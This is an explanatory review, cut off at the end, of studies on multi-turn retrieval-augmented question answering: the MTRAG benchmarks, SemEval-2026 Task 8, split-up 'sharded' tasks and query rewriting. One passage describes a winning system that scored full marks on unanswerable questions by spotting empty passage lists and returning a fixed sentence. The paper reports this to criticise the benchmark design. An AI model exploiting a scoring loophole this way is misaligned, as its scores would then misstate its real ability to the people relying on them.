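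When a question was underspecified, most models picked a plausible meaning and answered, even though their instructions explicitly told them to request more information. In tests by Bondarenko and colleagues, Qwen3-235B scored 0.57 on these questions and five other models scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Most of these models scored above 0.75 on answerable questions. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

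Models also scored lower on turns where the user asked for clarification than on ordinary follow-up questions. Users asked for clarification when the last reply was unclear or when they disagreed with it. A single-turn test can't detect this weakness because it has no earlier reply for the user to question.

### The SemEval-2026 competition

MTRAG-UN supplied the test questions for Task 8 of SemEval-2026, an annual set of language-processing competitions. Teams could compete in retrieval alone, in answering with the correct passages, or in the whole pipeline. Rosenthal, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 8* that 107 teams registered and 92 submissions were made, and that the harm from retrieval errors compounds.

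The organisers ranked answers by the harmonic mean of the grounding score $g$, the judge score $j$ and the overlap score $o$:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{g}+\dfrac{1}{j}+\dfrac{1}{o}}.$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the scores it combines. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole pipeline scored 0.65 from a judge, 0.27 for grounding and 0.25 for overlap. The harmonic mean of these scores is 0.32, while the ordinary average would be 0.39. A system can therefore rank low even when a judge rates its answers fairly well.

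In retrieval alone, Elchafei and colleagues scored an nDCG@5 of 0.43. Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, scored 0.55 and came third of 38 teams, while the best baseline scored 0.48. For the whole pipeline, they reused the same documents with a simple answering stage and reached a harmonic mean of 0.53. Better retrieval probably helped them, but the competition can't show how much because each team changed several things at once.

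Results for older models on the original MTRAG questions give a cleaner comparison. On the competition's website, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, GPT-4o has a harmonic mean of 0.60 with the correct passages and 0.53 with retrieved ones, while the annotators' answers score 0.89 and 0.81. Imperfect retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.07, but even with the correct passages it was 0.29 behind the annotators. Not all of that 0.29 gap comes from errors, because the overlap score is higher when an answer uses the annotators' own words.

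The competition's rankings combine questions from every stage of a conversation, so they show little about how reliability changes over turns. The Amsterdam team found that answers got worse over turns while retrieval did not clearly get worse, but they analysed only one system.

The sharpest criticism of the competition came from Bondarenko and colleagues, who placed first of 26 in answering questions when given the correct passages. In their system, seven models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini picked the best-grounded one. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best baseline. But all 97 unanswerable questions in that part of the competition came without passages, so a program could get full marks on them by checking for an empty list and returning a fixed sentence. Their system did this, and they report that it contributed 0.23 of the 0.78.

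They argue that future tests should attach irrelevant passages to the unanswerable questions, which would be closer to real use, where the trick doesn't work. They also point out that the ensemble still scored marginally higher than its best single member on answerable questions alone (0.785 against 0.782), so the trick did not account for all of its success.

The leaderboard also left out the 78 underspecified questions, about 15% of that test. The models did worst on these questions, and the winning ensemble did slightly worse on them than its best single member. GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident, well-supported answer over one that asked the user what they meant, so selecting for grounding can evidently make a system less likely to ask for clarification.

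Bondarenko and colleagues also object that annotators who searched by hand will have missed some of the evidence for broad questions, such as how to open a small business, because it may be scattered over many documents. A system that finds more than the annotators did can lose marks. They also had several language models check the annotators' answers and found what they call a notable fraction to be misleading or wrong, but they give no figure. One answer confused how long a cloud storage product keeps data with how long Watson Assistant does.

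The scores can miss failures that any user would notice. In one conversation, the user had heard that a software tool was not available in South America, and the system replied that it was available in São Paulo. The reply was correct and well supported, and the automatic judge rated it highly, but unlike the annotators' answer, it didn't tell the user that they were wrong. This matters in a conversation because the user can carry an uncorrected belief into the next question.

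Bondarenko and colleagues also doubt the reported agreement between the scores and human judgement. It may look good mainly because the comparison included both very strong and very weak answers. Agreement could be much lower among systems of similar quality, which a ranking has to separate. They benefited from the scores they criticise, which makes their criticism more credible. Small differences between systems on this leaderboard probably mean very little, but a fall from 0.82 to 0.58 in one model's grounding is harder to dismiss.

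### Other ways to build a conversation

In MTRAG, the annotators saw what the system had retrieved before they wrote the next question. Katsis and colleagues note that most earlier benchmarks lack this step. Some retrieved passages only once, at the start, which confines the whole conversation to those passages. Others searched for evidence only after the conversation was finished, so the answers and the evidence may not match.

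The MTRAG paper compares its benchmark with earlier ones, including TREC iKAT, a series of tests for conversational assistants. iKAT's 2023 edition has long answers, as MTRAG does, but the paper classifies it as lacking unanswerable questions, a range of domains and follow-ups that respond to live search results. For studying decline over turns, a fixed conversation has the advantage that its follow-ups are less likely to favour one retriever if nobody has adjusted them to that retriever's results.

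Having a language model write the conversations is much cheaper. Katsis and colleagues did this with the same four collections and called the result MTRAG-S:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Conversations | Average turns | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTRAG | Annotators | 110 | 7.7 | 842 |
| MTRAG-UN | Annotators | 666 | 8, cut off at the test question | 666 |
| MTRAG-S | Language model | 200 | 5.9 | 1,181 |

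The artificial conversations were easier. GPT-4o-mini's grounding score was 0.81 on them and 0.71 on the human-written ones, and Mixtral 8x22B's was 0.79 and 0.61. The artificial conversations also stayed closer to one subject, with 4.6 different relevant passages per conversation instead of 16.9. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to vary the passages made MTRAG hard. But the artificial questions were also longer, averaging 13.7 words against 8.6, which may have made them clearer. Hardly any were truly unanswerable, because the model kept writing questions that the documents could at least partly answer. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

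Katsis and colleagues limited the artificial conversations to eight turns. Beyond that, the simulated user tended to repeat questions, and the simulated assistant was more likely to make things up. An artificial benchmark of 30-turn conversations would therefore need careful checking before anyone could attribute a decline in its later turns to the system being tested.

### The missing single-turn version

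None of these benchmarks has a single-turn version, which Handa and Azad also found missing from MTRAG. Such a version would need the same correct answer and relevant passages as the multi-turn version. Better annotation or better scores would not provide one.

An approximate test would be to rewrite a later MTRAG question in full and send it without the history. If the retrieval score stayed near 0.47, the question itself would be hard. The results for standalone questions already suggest that this would often happen. But the rewritten question would depend on someone's interpretation of the conversation, and a mistake in that interpretation would be counted as difficulty in the question. The test would also need new relevance judgements, because the existing ones come from annotators who were trying to vary the passages as the conversation went on.

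Another test would ask each of MTRAG's seed questions as an opener and again after three or six turns on another subject. Rosenthal and colleagues did something similar with some underspecified questions, which they wrote separately and attached to the end of existing conversations. Any drop in the score would have to come from the history. But since a seed question doesn't depend on earlier turns, the test would measure only how much irrelevant earlier text hurts a system's performance.

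## The same question asked at once and asked in pieces

Researchers can take a complete question with a known answer, split it into clues, and have a simulated user reveal them one at a time, instead of writing a single-turn version of an existing conversation. This removes the problem of unequal questions, because the question is the same in both versions.

### One problem in three forms

This design comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models without retrieval. In one of its arithmetic problems, a boy called Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. Each model received the problem in three forms. FULL is the original text in one message. CONCAT is a list of all the clues, also in one message. In SHARDED, the user first asks how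 long Jay needs and then adds one clue per turn.

Jay's problem shows why SHARDED could be harder. The first four messages give the rate and the target, which suggest an answer of three hours. The fifth and last message adds that some snowballs melt, leaving only 12 of the 20 made each hour, so the correct answer is five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to correct itself.

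The gap between FULL and CONCAT measures how much performance drops when the problem is reworded as a list of clues, and the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED measures the further drop when those clues are spread over several turns.

Laban and colleagues did this with 600 tasks of six kinds, including Python functions, database queries and document summaries, and ran each task ten times on each of 15 models. GPT-4o-mini usually played the user, choosing the clue that best fitted the conversation and rephrasing it. On average, SHARDED scores were 39% below FULL scores, and scores fell for every combination of model and task except one, where the score barely changed. CONCAT scores were 95% of FULL scores, so nearly all of the drop seemed to come from spreading the task over several turns.

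That 95% partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. Before the main experiment, they discarded any task on which CONCAT scored less than 80% of FULL in trial runs. The 39% also needs some care because it averages relative losses over very different tasks. GPT-4o fell from 93.6 to 42.3 on database queries and from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries. The 13-point drop on summaries counts for slightly more than the 51-point drop on database queries because its relative loss was larger.

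Performance drops when a late clue changes the entire answer, not simply because a task is spread over several turns. When each turn added two more sentences to a translation job, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Asking a company assistant five separate questions about the staff handbook is probably more like the translation job than the problem about Jay's snowballs.

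Answering too early seems to be part of the problem. On code and arithmetic, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first answered in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some problems may both be hard and invite early answers. But correct programs from SHARDED conversations were also 27% longer than those from FULL, which suggests that models patch their earlier attempts instead of starting again.

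To test whether the number of pieces matters, Laban and colleagues cut each of 31 tasks into anything from two to eight pieces. They conclude that two pieces are enough to harm performance and that further cutting makes little difference. Their results for GPT-4o don't quite fit this. Its bad runs (the 10th percentile) scored 81 when the task came whole, 38 when it came in two pieces and 19 when it came in eight, while its good runs stayed around 90. GPT-4o-mini levelled off sooner. These are only two models, and tasks that can be cut into eight pieces are more complex than average, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*.

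### Good runs and bad runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can go well in one run and badly in the next. Laban and colleagues describe this with two numbers. If $S$ is the set of scores from repeated runs of one task, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S),$$

where $A$ is aptitude, the score in a good run, and $U$ is unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs. From FULL to SHARDED, average aptitude fell by 16% and average unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED, good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart.

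The paper illustrates the difference with a model whose average over ten tasks falls from 90% to 60%. The model might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. Trying again would be pointless in the first case but often worthwhile in the second, which the real results resemble more closely.

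On tasks with a right or wrong answer, unreliability largely follows from the success rate, so these scores don't show that models keep their ability in conversation and merely become erratic. With ten runs and the usual interpolation, any number of successes from two to eight gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every task, its aptitude would stay at almost exactly 100 and its unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 96. The finding is therefore that failures are spread over many tasks instead of concentrated in a few.

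There is better evidence that conversations amplify randomness. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability in FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, with the simulated user's temperature also at zero, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7. Some randomness remains even at zero, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

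### Repeats on newer models

The models in the 2025 experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues found larger losses on the same benchmark, including for GPT-5.2, which suggests less progress. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trains models to handle split-up tasks, reports losses of at least 31% before training.

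The problem has clearly persisted across several generations of models. However, the repeated tests are not fully independent. Microsoft published the code in its *Lost in Conversation* repository, so later researchers can reuse the same tasks and simulated user, along with any flaws they have.

*SCB* (2026) applied the three forms to spoken conversation systems. All four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT. But GPT-4o Realtime's 76.6% in SHARDED was below its 81.6% in CONCAT and above its 70.0% in FULL, so whether conversation hurt or helped it depends on which single-turn form is the baseline. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest FULL score, 85.0%, but scored only 55.0% in SHARDED.

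Even results for recent models are hard to interpret without matched questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests assistants that call software tools, Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the follow-ups are different requests from the opening ones, and the automatic judge has no access to tool results from earlier requests, so some of the decline may come from the scoring. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) studies users who revise their request. It does use matched single-turn controls, and it also finds losses.

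### Adding a search step

Handa and Azad added retrieval to the same design in September 2026. They used 750 multi-hop questions, which require finding one fact before it is clear what to look for next. They took 150 from each of five sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the two-, three- and four-step questions of MuSiQue. They tested ten models, from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with seven retrievers and with no retrieval at all. They ran each question five times in every setting, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations.

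The retrievers search in different ways. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever compares vectors, as in Lewis and colleagues' system, and RAPTOR does the same but adds summaries of groups of passages. HippoRAG, HippoRAG2, ToG-2 and LightRAG search a graph of people, places and things extracted from the passages. The collections were small, with 6,000 to 12,000 passages each, while MTRAG's smallest has 50,000.

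A conversation that Handa and Azad print shows how much can happen before a system reaches a correct answer. The user wants to know when a Real Housewives television series began, the one set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. WEKL is in Georgia, whose largest city is Atlanta, and The Real Housewives of Atlanta began on October 7, 2008. This run used Llama-3.3-70B as the model and HippoRAG as the retriever, with only the latest message as the query.

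The simulated user first asks when a certain series started. The search returns five useless passages, including one about a temple, and the model asks for details. The user then names the Real Housewives, and the search finds passages about the New York and Atlanta series. The model mentions both start dates but wrongly answers with New York's, March 4, 2008. In the third message, the user says the series is from the largest city of the state. The search returns the same five useless passages as the first time, and the model asks for details again. Finally, the user adds that the state is where WEKL transmits. The search finds a passage about the station but none about the series, yet the model answers correctly.

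Handa and Azad's formula for a turn does not add retrieved passages to the history, so by the fourth turn the model no longer had the passage about the Atlanta series. The date was still in the history only because the model had mentioned it in its own wrong reply. Without that mention, the model would have had to produce the date from its training.

### How much the systems lost

When the query contained all the user's messages so far, average F1 fell from 43.6 in FULL to 38.5 in SHARDED, the 11.7% loss mentioned earlier. Without retrieval, it fell from 23.0 to 19.0, or 17%. Retrieval made the relative loss smaller but the absolute loss slightly larger, at 5.1 points against 4.0, so these results don't show that retrieval protects a system. The loss also appeared when a language model judged the answers of three of the ten models for correctness, rather than by counting words as F1 does.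 The gap was then 3.8 points, compared with 4.1 in F1.

F1 did not fall more on questions with longer chains of facts. On MuSiQue, it fell by 6.2 points for two-step questions, 2.1 for three-step ones and 2.4 for four-step ones. But the four-step questions scored only 20.0 even in FULL, so their score had little room to fall.

The size of the drop varied widely between models. Gemma-4-31B lost almost nothing, slipping from 44.3 to 43.6, while Qwen3-14B fell from 39.0 to 29.5. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points. Llama-3.3-70B began about five points ahead of Gemma and finished level with it. Although Gemma's average held steady, its good runs improved from 48.1 to 51.2 and its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0. The good runs may have improved because SHARDED gives a model several attempts at each question.

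HippoRAG2 had the highest FULL score of the seven retrievers and the largest loss, 6.8 points. Handa and Azad conclude that single-turn quality does not predict how robust a retriever is in conversation. That is true of the size of the loss, but choosing a system by its single-turn scores would still have worked well here, because HippoRAG2 also had the highest score in SHARDED and GPT-5.6 Luna was still the best model.

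### Rewording or turns

The three forms make it possible to split the total loss in two:

$$\text{FULL} - \text{SHARDED} = (\text{FULL} - \text{CONCAT}) + (\text{CONCAT} - \text{SHARDED}).$$

The first bracket shows the loss from rewording, and the second shows the loss from spreading the clues over turns. A negative number means a gain. The averages in the last row are calculated from Handa and Azad's figures for the seven retrievers, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

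| F1 points | FULL score | Cost of rewording | Cost of turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
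| Average of the seven retrievers | 43.6 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |

With BM25, F1 drops from 36.5 to 24.8 when the question becomes a list of clues, even in a single turn. Recall@5 falls from 45.6% to 18.6%. A likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm trying to find out" contain words that are rare in encyclopedia text, and BM25 gives rare words a high weight. Spreading the clues over several turns brings F1 back up to 30.0, because the system searches several times and each search can find something the others missed.

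Unlike BM25, HippoRAG loses more when the question is split across turns than when it is reworded. A language model first extracts the names from the query, so the phrasing around them has little effect. Rewording lowers the score by only 1.4 points, and Recall@5 rises slightly, from 61.7% to 65.1%. Splitting the question across turns lowers the score by another 3.4 points. Handa and Azad call BM25's failure "lost in translation" and HippoRAG's "lost in conversation".

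On average, rewording the question lowers scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading it over several turns raises them by about 0.6. "Multi-turn degradation", Handa and Azad's term for the overall loss, is therefore misleading. In this test, a user who typed all the clues into one message would have got slightly worse answers than one who gave them over several turns. A developer who relied on the term might work on the model's memory when the problem is the search query.

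This seems to contradict Laban and colleagues, who found that rewording did little harm and that most of the harm came from splitting the question across turns, but the tasks differ. In their experiment, the messages contained everything the model needed, while here the wording also affects what the search finds. Handa and Azad also screened their questions differently, checking without retrieval that CONCAT kept at least 80% of the FULL score on each set. That check would not detect clues that a language model can use but a search engine cannot.

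Splitting a question across turns may still do harm that doesn't show in the average. SHARDED gives a system extra searches and extra attempts at an answer, and the scoring counts the best attempt. Without retrieval, the system gets no extra searches, and splitting the question lowers its score by 1.5 points even though the best attempt still counts. So the 0.6-point difference with retrieval probably includes a real loss from splitting the question, outweighed by the benefit of extra searches and attempts.

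BM25's figure may also depend on details of the CONCAT message. By the last turn of a SHARDED conversation, the query contains much the same clues as the CONCAT message, yet BM25's recall is 30.3% in SHARDED and 18.6% in CONCAT. Laban and colleagues put an instruction at the top of the CONCAT list, and if Handa and Azad kept it in the search query, it could have lowered BM25's recall. In a side experiment, restating all the clues after an introductory sentence lowered BM25's recall further, though it brought HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 back to roughly their FULL scores. When BM25 is excluded, rewording lowers scores by 4.8 points on average and the turns lower them by 0.1, so the main conclusion still holds.

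### Finding the evidence and using it

Handa and Azad argue that models often fail to use evidence that the search found. When only the latest message formed the query, the searches over a whole conversation retrieved 61.0% of the supporting passages, compared with 56.7% for the single search in FULL, yet F1 was 7.1 points lower. HippoRAG2 retrieved 74.8% of the supporting passages, compared with 70.7% in FULL, but scored 9.9 points lower.

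This comparison unfairly favors SHARDED, because its four searches can return up to 20 different passages, while FULL gets five. If the model receives only the current turn's passages, as the formula implies, it no longer has most of those 20 when it gives its final answer. The last search alone found 43.2% of the supporting passages. Some apparent failures to use evidence could therefore have happened because the model didn't have the evidence when it answered.

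HippoRAG is a better example. When the query contained all the messages so far, its last search found 63.2% of the supporting passages, slightly more than the 61.7% it found in FULL, but its F1 was still 4.8 points lower.

The conversations that found the evidence may not be the ones that gave the bad answers, and averages like these would not show the difference. To rule this out, Handa and Azad paired each FULL run with the corresponding SHARDED run and kept only the 54,876 pairs, about a quarter of the total, in which both runs retrieved every supporting passage. In these pairs, F1 was 73.7 in FULL and 62.1 in SHARDED, the 11.6-point gap reported earlier. Almost half of the HotpotQA pairs qualified, but only 0.5% of the pairs with four-step questions did.

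Two features of the comparison probably inflate the gap. First, the SHARDED runs could collect their passages over several turns, so the model may never have had them all at once. Second, a SHARDED conversation ends as soon as the model gives an exactly correct answer, so conversations that ended early had fewer searches in which to complete the set of passages. The conversations with a complete set would then include a disproportionate number in which the model had trouble answering correctly. Counting only conversations whose last search found every passage would solve the first problem but not the second.

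Even so, missing passages can't easily explain why the gap was 4.0 points for Gemma and 19.0 for Qwen3-14B, since both models worked with the same retrievers and questions. Some models evidently handle evidence that arrives in pieces much better than others, perhaps because they write the useful facts into their replies and can use them in later turns. The four smallest models all lost between 17 and 19 points.

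### More variable answers

With retrieval, unreliability rose from 13.4 points in FULL to 19.7 in SHARDED, an increase of 47%. Good runs lost 1.9 points, while bad runs lost 8.2. Handa and Azad describe this as consistent with Laban and colleagues' result. But unreliability didn't rise in Handa and Azad's runs without retrieval, which are the closest match to the earlier experiment. It was 16.5 points in FULL and 16.3 in SHARDED, and good and bad runs declined by about the same amount.

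Part of the increase with retrieval may come from the simulated user. In FULL, all five runs start from the same text, so a retriever like BM25 returns the same passages every time. In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini rewords the clues in each run, which can change the passages retrieved and therefore the answers. Handa and Azad looked at one clue, about the 2010 census, and found 11 different wordings in 15 conversations.

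A fairer baseline would ask the complete question in five different wordings, since real users don't all phrase a question the same way. FULL would then probably look less reliable than it does now.

### Simulated users and generous scoring

The simulated user generally follows its instructions. Laban and colleagues read 200 conversations and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of them. It is harder to tell whether real people behave as the instructions prescribe.

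In one of Handa and Azad's examples, the user wants to know who married someone, then explains that this person married a man who starred in something, and then that the something is Marcus Welby, M.D. Hardly anyone would ask that way. They would probably ask who starred in Marcus Welby, M.D. and then ask about that actor's wife. The rules for writing the clues explicitly forbid such intermediate questions, because they would do part of the model's reasoning. But these questions are natural in a chat, make good search queries, and might well be easier for a system than the full question. The loss in reliability from rewording therefore applies to this style of clue, and could be smaller with more natural wording.

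Incomplete messages are common. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to convey a fully specified task through a chat interface passed on all of it only 34% of the time. SHARDED is easier than real conversation in one respect, because its users eventually supply every detail if the conversation continues to the end. Real users also misunderstand replies and give up in frustration. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results underestimate the losses in real conversations, though they call their own experiment a stress test and not a measurement of natural dialogue.

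Other research offers some evidence that simulated users are too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and the systems under test succeeded more often with them than with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, describes simulators as an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Both could be right, because a simulator might be good enough to compare two assistants and still give the wrong success rate for each.

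In the matched design, the success rate matters because only SHARDED involves a simulated conversation. A simulated user who is too cooperative raises the SHARDED score and makes the loss look too small, while clues that no person would write lower the score and make the loss look too large. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

The scoring favours SHARDED. Both studies count the best answer in a conversation and stop when an answer is correct, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards lucky early guesses. Handa and Azad sometimes ask which of two films has the older director. A model could name one film at one turn and the other at the next, and get full marks without any information about either director. The Real Housewives conversation also got full marks, although a real user might have accepted the New York date.

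Ending the conversation at a correct answer also means the score misses cases where the system would later have switched to a wrong one. Scoring the last answer of a complete conversation would be closer to what users experience and would probably show a larger loss.

Finally, the conversations are short. The examples that Handa and Azad print have between two and five user messages, and Laban and colleagues' tasks usually have three to five pieces. Every message in a conversation also concerns the same question. A real chat at turn 20 may contain several abandoned topics, and neither experiment tests how a system handles them.

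## Tests of how the search query is rewritten

Handa and Azad's systems searched with the user's own words, either the latest message or all of the user's messages joined. Many systems have a language model rewrite the message before searching. Researchers have compared these options on several benchmarks, and some results seem to conflict.

### Five ways to ask about a price

*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the retrieval part of the SemEval competition. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks "What about the pricing?" during a conversation about IBM Cloud Object Storage, a file storage service. Suppose the user had earlier asked "What is IBM Cloud Object Storage?" and "How does it protect my files?"

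The simplest query is the user's last message, unchanged. This requires no extra processing and can't introduce a mistake, but "What about the pricing?" matches any page about prices.

Joining all the user's messages puts the product's name back into the query, but it also brings back the question about protecting files, which the user is no longer asking. Some systems also add their own replies, which makes the query much longer.

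A language model can instead read the history and write the query "What is the pricing for IBM Cloud Object Storage?" This query is short and complete, but the search now depends on whether the model understood the conversation. To reduce that risk, a system can send the rewrite and the user's last message together.

The remaining option is to train the retriever on conversations, so that it turns the whole history directly into a vector without composing a new question. It learns which earlier words still matter from examples that pair conversations with the right passages. This training takes a lot of data. *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* (2024) lists 45,450 training questions in TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations that move between topics. MTRAG has 842 questions in all, which Meng and Ilvovsky, in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, considered too few for stable training.

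### What a rewrite gains

On both IBM benchmarks, rewriting beat the last message with every retriever:

| Recall@5 | MTRAG, last message | MTRAG, rewrite | MTRAG-UN, last message | MTRAG-UN, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BGE | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Granite R2 | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Elser | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The choice of query can change which retriever looks better. On MTRAG-UN, BGE scored lower than BM25 with raw messages as queries but higher with rewritten ones.

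Rewriting the query raised Elser's score by 0.03 on MTRAG and 0.09 on MTRAG-UN. MTRAG-UN has far more non-standalone questions, and rewriting helped these most, raising their score from 0.39 to 0.52, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for standalone questions. But if only about 18% of MTRAG-UN's questions were non-standalone, as in MTRAG, the gain would still average 0.07. Rosenthal and colleagues also used a newer rewriting model for MTRAG-UN, GPT-OSS 20B, which probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

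The "standalone" questions in MTRAG-UN gained from rewriting, although a complete question should not need it. They probably depended on the conversation more than their label suggests, like the earlier question about whether dialogue skills were necessary, which never named the product. Athanasiou and colleagues found that the gain from rewriting came from context rather than tidier wording. They gave their rewriter different amounts of history on MTRAG, with Elser as the retriever. With no history, Recall@5 was 0.490, hardly better than the 0.483 for raw messages. It rose to 0.506 with two earlier user messages and 0.528 with four, after which more history made little difference.

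Adding the system's own replies to the rewriter's input barely changed the average. Athanasiou and colleagues still included three replies, in case a user asked about something only the system had mentioned.

Retrieval can be worse with a weak rewriter than with no rewriter. FlanT5, an older and smaller model, lowered Recall@5 to 0.463, which Athanasiou and colleagues attribute to rewrites that were too general. Among newer models given the same plain instructions, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.513, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.527 and GPT-4o 0.541.

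### Keyword lists, invented passages and combinations

Athanasiou and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 write several kinds of query. The examples below are their versions of the pricing question, and the scores are averages over MTRAG with Elser:

| Kind of query | Example | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | "What about the pricing?" | 0.483 |
| Plain rewrite | "What is the pricing for IBM Cloud Object Storage?" | 0.527 |
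| Rewrite in the documents' vocabulary | "IBM Cloud Object Storage pricing tiers and cost structure" | 0.541 |
| Rewrite after step-by-step reasoning | "IBM Cloud Object Storage full pricing breakdown" | 0.521 |
| Rewrite with keywords | "IBM Cloud Object Storage pricing cost GB month tier" | 0.501 |
| Rewrite with an invented passage | "IBM Cloud Object Storage offers flexible pricing based on storage class" and so on | 0.485 |

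One rewriting method searches with a made-up answer, which may resemble the real documents more closely than a question does. On MTRAG this barely improved on searching with the raw message, and on the finance posts it lowered recall from 0.419 to 0.392.

Meng and Ilvovsky are more critical of keyword lists and invented documents. They report that both "consistently hurt performance" by distorting what the user meant and giving rare words too much weight, but they publish no scores for this. The two teams agree that a plain rewrite works better than either method.

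The winning system nevertheless used both. It sent five different queries for each question and merged the results. The three least reliable kinds of query shared a single vote, weighted at 5–15%. Athanasiou and colleagues report a Recall@5 of 0.607 with reranking, compared with 0.594 for a plain rewrite alone with the same reranker. They attribute their success to the variety of queries, but the other four queries added only 1.3 points.

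Joining the rewrite to the last message is a combination that takes less computation. Meng and Ilvovsky measured it on MTRAG one step at a time, with a dense retriever. The nDCG@5 was 0.351 for the last message alone, 0.394 for the organisers' rewrites, and 0.414 for Meng and Ilvovsky's own rewrites by GPT-5.2. Sending the last message along with the rewrite added 0.0006, which is practically zero for retrieval, though they describe it as a consistent improvement.

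Giving the model that writes the answer both the rewrite and the original message did help, raising the harmonic mean of its answer scores from 0.581 to 0.592. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that a rewrite alone ties the answer to the rewriter's interpretation. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) reports a similar result on QuAC, which involves no searching. F1 was 64.6 with the rewritten question alone, 65.8 with the original question and the history, and 67.3 with the rewritten question and the history. A rewrite seems to lose something that matters more for answering than for searching.

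### When earlier messages help a search

Katsis and colleagues found that adding earlier turns to the query made retrieval worse than using the last message alone, and often brought back the same passages. But Handa and Azad got better answers with six of their seven retrievers when they joined all the user's messages than when they used only the last one. The system's own replies can't explain the difference, because Katsis and colleagues also tested the user's messages without those replies.

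The conversations differ more. Handa and Azad's users reveal one question in pieces, so the joined messages contain all of it by the last turn. Each piece is nearly useless alone because it refers to "that person" or "that film". MTRAG's users ask a series of questions. Annotators considered most of these understandable alone, and were trying to move on to new passages. In the pricing example, a joined query would keep finding pages about file protection after the user had lost interest in them.

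Handa and Azad's recall figures fit this explanation. With joined messages, the last search found 51.3% of the supporting passages and all the searches in a conversation together found 55.8%, so the earlier searches added only 4.5 points. With the latest message alone, the last search found 43.2% and all the searches together found 61.0%, a difference of 17.8 points. Joined queries were evidently repetitive here too, or at least found few new passages. The repetition did less harm, because the user needed the same evidence throughout the conversation.

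The usefulness of old messages probably depends on whether the relevant passages stay the same, which can happen even when the user asks several questions. QReCC, the dataset from *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, consists of successive questions, but most of its conversations stay on one topic. *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* notes that questions in the same conversation often have identical correct passages. Old messages should be useful in QReCC, but less so in TopiOCQA, where a typical conversation has more than ten turns and at least three topics.

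The effect also depends on the type of retriever. BM25 was the exception in Handa and Azad's test. Relative to the complete question, it lost 6.5 F1 points when it received all the messages and only 3.6 when it received the latest. Its last search also found fewer supporting passages with all the messages (30.3%) than with the latest (35.5%). BM25 cannot recognise that a word is filler or belongs to an earlier part of the conversation, while a trained retriever can learn to ignore such words. *TopiOCQA* (2021) found a similar split: BM25 worked better with rewrites than with the full history, while a dense retriever trained on the conversations worked better with the full history.

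This explanation is likely but untested. None of these studies ran the same retrievers on both kinds of conversation, and Katsis and colleagues give no scores for their joined queries, so the size of the disagreement is unknown.

### How rewrites go wrong

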